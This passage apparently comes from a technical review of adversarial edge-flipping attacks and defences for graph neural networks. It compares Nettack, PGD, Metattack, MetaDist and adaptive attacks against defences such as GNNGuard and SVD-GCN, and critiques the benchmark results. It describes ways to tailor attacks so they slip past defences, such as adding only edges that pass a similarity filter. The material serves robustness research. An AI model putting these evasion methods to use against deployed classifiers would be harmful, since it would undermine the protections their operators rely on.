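The simplest explanation is that the feature versions of the attacks still changed edges. That would also explain why Nettack beat FGA in this test, even though exact scoring gives it no advantage on features. The benchmark also lists only 2,250 runs for results that should have needed 9,000, which adds to the doubt. Comparing the adjacency matrices before and after an attack would show whether edges changed. Until that is checked, these scores can't be used as evidence about feature attacks.

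### Other reruns

Wu and colleagues (2024) also tested many GNN designs in a common framework, using Nettack, Metattack and random changes. They included neither FGA nor PGD, so their results cannot confirm the benchmark's ranking. As in the benchmark, results depended heavily on the victim model and the graph, with the most robust model under Metattack differing from one graph to another.

In the single-target results in *EvA*, the 2025 paper on a genetic attack, PR-BCD did best relative to EvA when only one flip was allowed. In the benchmark, it also did best relative to Nettack at the smallest budget. Both findings fit the argument that gradients don't capture interactions between flips, although Nettack's greedy search misses many of them too.

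### Reading a recent claim: MetaDist

Peng and Xu claim that their 2026 attack, MetaDist, sets "a new state-of-the-art in all settings" on four datasets, but those settings all involve the same kind of attack.

| Setting | Peng and Xu's choice | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Global | The results do not bear on Nettack or FGA as targeted attacks |
| Timing | Poisoning, with a surrogate retrained after every flip | PGD with fixed weights is a weak competitor |
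| Access | Training data and typically the victim's architecture, but not its weights | The attacker may know more than in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark |
| Surrogate | GCN | Tests on GCN victims may favour it |
| Permitted flips | Adding or deleting edges anywhere | The search space is far larger than for a direct attack on one node |
| Budget | Δ edges, counted as 2Δ matrix entries | This matches the usual count of one flip per edge |
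| Tuning | Competitors use the settings from their own papers | Some may be poorly tuned for these graphs |

Metattack is the most informative comparison because it has the same aim and also accounts for retraining. Beating PGD means little here, because a GCN retrained on the graph PGD had altered was slightly more accurate than one trained on the clean graph.

MetaDist compares the class probabilities predicted by two models, a "teacher" first trained on the clean graph and a "student" trained on the altered graph. The attack searches for edges that make these predictions diverge, and it updates the teacher slightly after each round of student training. Peng and Xu measure the divergence with reverse KL, which averages the log ratio of the student's probabilities to the teacher's, using the student's probabilities as weights. They argue that this loss directs the attack towards nodes the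 student is uncertain about.

With two classes, the argument is easy to check. Let p be the teacher's probability for its preferred class and q the student's probability for the same class. The total size of the gradient with respect to the student's class scores is then

- cross-entropy: 2(1 − q)
- negative probability, the loss of an earlier attack called GraD: 2q(1 − q)
- reverse KL: 2q(1 − q) · |log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p))|

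For a teacher with p = 0.9, these give:

| Student's q | Cross-entropy | Negative probability | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.42 | 1.28 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Reverse KL avoids the main fault of cross-entropy, which gives the most weight to nodes that the student already gets confidently wrong. But it peaks near q = 0.33, where the student has already changed its prediction, so it uses part of the budget to make existing errors more confident. Peng and Xu want this because such errors should be harder for a defence to correct. The loss also gives no weight to nodes on which teacher and student are equally uncertain, although these may be the easiest to push across the decision boundary.

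Peng and Xu add that reverse KL's larger gradients make it easier to pick the best edge. But the attack flips the edge with the largest useful gradient, and doubling every gradient would not change which edge that is. Any benefit must therefore come from how the loss weights different nodes.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that MetaDist is better than Metattack and similar methods at global edge poisoning under Peng and Xu's settings. A fairer test of how much better it is would give each attack the same number of tuning trials and include victim models that differ from the GCN surrogate.

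## Testing attacks on defended models

An attack can do well against an undefended model with flips that are easy to block, such as adding edges to papers that share none of the target's words. Comparisons therefore often include defended models, which have some protection against altered graphs. With these models, there is also the question of whether the attacker knows about the defence.

### The main kinds of defence

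The simplest defences remove edges between dissimilar nodes. GCN-Jaccard, from the same 2019 paper as the integrated-gradients attack, does this once, before training. For each edge in a citation graph, it divides the number of words the two papers share by the number of words found in either, and deletes the edge if the result is below a threshold. At every layer of the model, GNNGuard compares the nodes' current representations, gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes and drops the weakest edges.

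Low-rank cleaning treats the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns, some strong and some weak. SVD-GCN keeps only the strongest, because Nettack's edge flips mostly affect the weak ones. GARNET builds a new graph from the strongest patterns and then prunes it.

Robust aggregation changes how a node combines its neighbours' features so that a few unusual neighbours cannot dominate. ElasticGNN allows sharp differences across some edges while smoothing features across the rest. RUNG reduces or removes the influence of neighbours whose features are very different from the node's own.

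Other defences change how the model is trained. GRAND randomly blanks out some features, spreads the rest through the graph, and trains the model to give the same predictions for several versions of the features produced this way.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

In the five-node graph, a feature filter would delete any edge the attacker added from t to x or y. The attacker could then only delete edges, which is not enough to get t misclassified. In a real graph, the attacker has more edges to choose from, and some may pass the filter. For example, if two papers have 20 words each and share one, their Jaccard similarity is 1/39, or about 0.026, which passes a threshold of 0.01. An attacker who knows about the filter can limit the search to edges that pass it, and so avoid wasting the budget on edges that the defence deletes.

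An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and picked seven before running any experiments: GCN-Jaccard, SVD-GCN, GNNGuard, GRAND, RobustGCN, ProGNN and Soft-Median-GDC. RobustGCN represents nodes as probability distributions and gives less weight to uncertain ones. ProGNN learns a cleaner graph during training, and Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbours with an approximate median.

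Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked each defence before and after training, targeting both single nodes and whole graphs, on five splits of Cora ML and Citeseer. The single-node tests used 120 nodes per split, in six groups by degree, with budgets of up to twice the target's degree. To give the defences a fair chance, the researchers tuned them for robustness while keeping their clean accuracy constant. They tuned an undefended GCN in the same way.

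SVD-GCN shows what adapting an attack involves. The low-rank step removes many flips and makes the gradients unstable. During the search, the attack therefore replaces the cleaned version of the altered graph with

cleaned(A) + (changes to A) ∘ weights,

where each weight estimates how much of a flip would survive the cleaning. The final test uses the real defence. With flips amounting to only 2 per cent of the edges, accuracy on Cora ML fell below 24 per cent. The first working version of this attack took about three days to develop, compared with half an hour for GCN-Jaccard.

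The baselines were standard attacks planned on an ordinary GCN and then transferred to the defended model. For single targets, the baseline was Nettack, and for whole graphs it was the strongest of several attacks. On average, the adaptive attacks lowered robustness scores by 40 per cent relative to these baselines, as in a fall from 50 to 30, not by 40 percentage points of accuracy. The score for single targets is the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. For whole graphs, it is the area between that curve and the accuracy of a model that ignores edges.

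Almost half the defences did worse than the undefended GCN. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their developers had reported. Deleting edges was unusually effective against these two and GNNGuard. This makes sense for GNNGuard, which can filter out harmful edges but cannot restore missing ones.

### The altered graphs as a minimum test

Mujkanovic and colleagues published the altered graphs so that others could test new defences on them without designing an attack. If a defence loses its advantage over an undefended model on even one of these graphs, it is not robust in the worst case.

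Passing the test proves much less, because in 15 of 16 comparisons the attack designed for a particular model damaged it more than attacks transferred from other models. SVD-GCN, for example, would partly pass a test made from the graphs for the other defences, although its own adaptive attack ruins it. The stored graphs can also help judge a new attack. If the new attack does less damage to a defended model than the stored graphs do at the same budget, it is a weak test of that defence.

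### The 2026 results

Ngo and colleagues ran their six attacks and L1D-RND, the random control, against nine defended models. The attacks used the same fixed surrogates as before and no information about the defences. The table gives misclassification rates with one flip, averaged over all seven methods and the three homophilic graphs. NoisyGNN and GCORN are two more defences that alter training.

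| Victim | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| GARNET | 18.3% | 19.5% |
| RUNG (no Pubmed result) | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| GRAND | 19.0% | 21.6% |
| GCORN (no Pubmed result) | 20.9% | 21.3% |
| ElasticGNN | 22.0% | 24.7% |
| NoisyGNN | 22.3% | 23.8% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 23.0% | 26.6% |
| RobustGCN | 26.7% | 29.5% |
| GCN, undefended | 27.6% | 29.9% |

GNNGuard performs far better than the other defences, while RobustGCN is barely better than no defence. With five flips, GNNGuard's average rises to 17.6 per cent. In these one-flip averages, every defence does worse after retraining, although Ngo and colleagues conclude that poisoning is generally easier to defend against than evasion.

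NoisyGNN's average is probably too low. On Pubmed, FGA and PGD score exactly 0.00 against it at every budget, before and after retraining, while Nettack reaches 60.5 per cent with five flips. These zeros are more likely to be failed runs than the result of a defence that stops two attacks completely but fails against a third.

A very strong defence also makes attacks hard to rank. With one flip on Cora and no retraining, all seven methods scored between 6.3 and 8.4 per cent against GNNGuard. The best and worst differ by about one target per run, well within the variation between runs.

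L1D-RND, the control, had the highest misclassification rate in 19 of 45 defended settings before retraining and 18 of 45 after. The 45 settings cover three graphs, five budgets and only three of the nine defended models. GRAND is probably one of the three. If so, it accounts for most of these 37 results, since L1D-RND had the highest rate in 26 of 30 settings against GRAND. The next table gives rates on Cora after retraining.

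| Victim | L1D-RND, one flip | L1D-RND, five flips | Nettack, one flip | Nettack, five flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, undefended | 15.5% | 34.7% | 33.5% | 63.1% |
| RobustGCN | 16.4% | 36.0% | 32.9% | 62.0% |
| GRAND | 36.8% | 66.1% | 18.9% | 54.3% |

GRAND reduced Nettack's success but roughly doubled that of the control, which simply adds edges to well-connected nodes. If GRAND had been tested only against Nettack, it would have looked like an improvement. Ngo and colleagues suggest that defences are designed for optimised attacks and may not protect against cruder changes.

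The ranking of the attacks also depends on the defence. FGA had the best average rank against ElasticGNN and the second worst against GARNET. Nettack had the best average rank overall, so beating it on one defended model is only weak evidence that a new attack is better in general.

### A score of zero on Chameleon

On Chameleon, every method scored 0.00 per cent against GNNGuard at every budget, before and after retraining. Ngo and colleagues explain that GNNGuard had removed all the edges. Flipping edges therefore could not change the model's predictions. Linked pages in this heterophilic graph tend to be dissimilar, so the filter flags ordinary edges as suspicious.

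This is not robustness in any useful sense, because the model no longer uses the information that a GNN is meant to use. The misclassification rate does not reflect this, since the benchmark attacks only nodes that the victim already classifies correctly. A program that put every page in the same class would also score zero. It would classify roughly a fifth of Chameleon's pages correctly, all the targets would come from that fifth, and no attack could change its predictions for them.

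Comparing the defended model's clean accuracy over all test nodes with that of an undefended GCN and a model without edges, all trained on the same split, exposes the problem. A defended model that does no better than the model without edges gains no accuracy from the graph. Suppose such a model is 37 per cent accurate and never changes its predictions, while a GCN is 50 per cent accurate and an attack flips a fifth of its correct predictions. The GCN still classifies 40 per cent of the nodes correctly, so it is more accurate even under attack.

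Comparing the defended model with an edge-free one would be decisive on Cora, where edges add more than 20 points of accuracy. The result would be less clear on Chameleon, where the GCN led by only four points after Platonov and colleagues removed the duplicates. A more direct check is to delete every edge and count how many predictions change. If none do, the model was not using the graph. The whole-graph score that Mujkanovic and colleagues use includes a similar check, because it gives zero to a model that only matches the edge-free one.

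GNNGuard's results on Squirrel are also suspect. Four of the seven methods scored exactly 35.73 per cent at every budget, before and after retraining. Removing all the edges would have given zero, so the cause must be different. Whatever the cause, a score that stays the same when the attacker makes five times as many flips is little use for judging the attack. The benchmark still ranks the methods, and L1D-RND has an average rank of 1.00 against GNNGuard on the two heterophilic graphs, apparently because it comes first in the table and ties go to the earlier row.

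Other low scores on heterophilic graphs are ambiguous for the same reason. GRAND's average one-flip rate before retraining was 19.0 per cent on the homophilic graphs and 3.3 per cent on the heterophilic ones. Ngo and colleagues call this a sharp deterioration, although a lower rate means fewer attacks succeeded. GRAND may well be a poor classifier on the heterophilic graphs, but its clean accuracy is needed to determine that.

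### Should the attacker know the defence?

Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that only adaptive attacks give a meaningful estimate of robustness. Any attack gives an upper limit on robustness, because a better one might do more damage, and a transferred attack can leave that limit far too high. They point to research on images, where attackers who took the defence into account broke most of the defences examined. They argue that researchers who propose a defence should have to make a serious attempt to break it.

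Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that warning but consider it more practical to assume that neither side knows the other's model or strategy, and they leave attacks tailored to each defence out of their benchmark. Mujkanovic and colleagues partly agree, noting that transferred attacks matter for security because a real attacker is unlikely to know everything. The two groups are largely answering different questions. Testing with transferred attacks estimates how often a standard method would succeed against an operator whose defence is secret, but it cannot show that the defence would survive once attackers learned or guessed what it was.

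The 2026 benchmark includes one adaptive comparison. Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD directly on ElasticGNN and RobustGCN, as well as on its usual GCN surrogate, and described the differences as marginal. The table gives misclassification rates before retraining.

| Victim and graph | PR-BCD version | One flip | Two flips | Five flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticGNN, Cora | Adaptive | 24.8% | 30.7% | 50.1% |
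| ElasticGNN, Cora | Fixed surrogate | 24.7% | 32.0% | 50.4% |
| RobustGCN, Cora | Adaptive | 27.7% | 49.3% | 62.9% |
| RobustGCN, Cora | Fixed surrogate | 32.4% | 58.0% | 64.9% |
| RobustGCN, Squirrel | Adaptive | 37.7% | 46.4% | 47.7% |
| RobustGCN, Squirrel | Fixed surrogate | 35.5% | 41.5% | 49.1% |

One of the benchmark's captions swaps the two labels, but the scores marked non-adaptive match those for the fixed surrogate elsewhere in the paper.

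These results are weak evidence that knowing the defence makes little difference. On Cora with two flips, the adaptive attack on RobustGCN did almost nine points worse than the fixed one. An attacker with full knowledge can always reuse the flips planned on a GCN, so a well-run adaptive attack should never do noticeably worse. More likely, the search through the defended model went badly. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that gradients taken through a defence can be misleading, and that a strong attack may need a modified version of the model, a different loss and new settings. For each budget, they also keep the strongest result from all their attempts, including attacks transferred from other models. The 2026 comparison also leaves out GNNGuard, which has the best scores and is therefore the defence for which the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks matters most.

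An experimenter comparing FGA, PGD and Nettack can use both designs. Planning the flips on a shared surrogate shows which attack works best against a defence it was not designed for. In an adaptive test, every attack needs to be adapted to a comparable degree, because adapting only the gradient attacks would give them an advantage unrelated to how they search. FGA and PGD can take gradients through the defended model. Nettack cannot, but it can skip edges that a filter would delete, or include the survival weights from the SVD-GCN attack in its scores.

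### Graph transformers and prompt-tuned models

The same problem arises with newer kinds of model, even undefended ones. In a graph transformer, every node can use information from every other node, and the edges are represented through extra inputs, such as the number of steps between two nodes. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, point out that PGD and PR-BCD cannot be applied directly to many of these models, because the extra inputs have no useful gradient. For example, the number of steps is always a whole number, so it cannot change gradually.

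They attack a smoother copy of the model. The copy must give the same predictions as the original on any real graph, change continuously between graphs, and take little extra computation. For Graphormer, a transformer that uses path lengths, they treat an edge of weight w as having length 1/w, so edges of weight 1 keep their usual length and edges of weight 0 are infinitely long. An edge of weight 0.4 has length 2.5, so the copy uses a value halfway between those the model learned for two and three steps.

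Foth and colleagues adapted attacks to five graph transformers and found that some were less robust than ordinary GNNs. In graph classification tests, injecting nodes while changing 2 per cent of the edges could halve accuracy. Without such adapted attacks, an experimenter would have to transfer edge flips from a GCN. If those flips did little damage, the transformer might be robust, or it might process the graph too differently from the GCN for the flips to transfer.

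Prompt-tuned graph models keep a pre-trained GNN fixed and learn a small addition to its input, called a prompt, from a few labelled nodes in a new graph. *GPROMPTSHIELD* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attacking the new graph with Metattack could make existing prompts harmful. Its defence gives separate prompts to nodes that look vulnerable or suspicious because they have few neighbours, differ from their neighbours, or are on edges that a detector has flagged.

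Song and colleagues test this defence against both gray-box Metattack and white-box adaptive attacks, which is better than using either alone. However, the adaptive attacks they describe come from earlier work, apparently by Mujkanovic and colleagues, that designed one for each of seven types of defence. If Song and colleagues reused those attacks unchanged, the attacks were adapted to older defences and not to the prompts, so the test is closer to the minimum test with published graphs. An attack adapted to the prompts would account for their rules, for instance by adding only edges that keep a node similar enough to its neighbours to avoid the filter.
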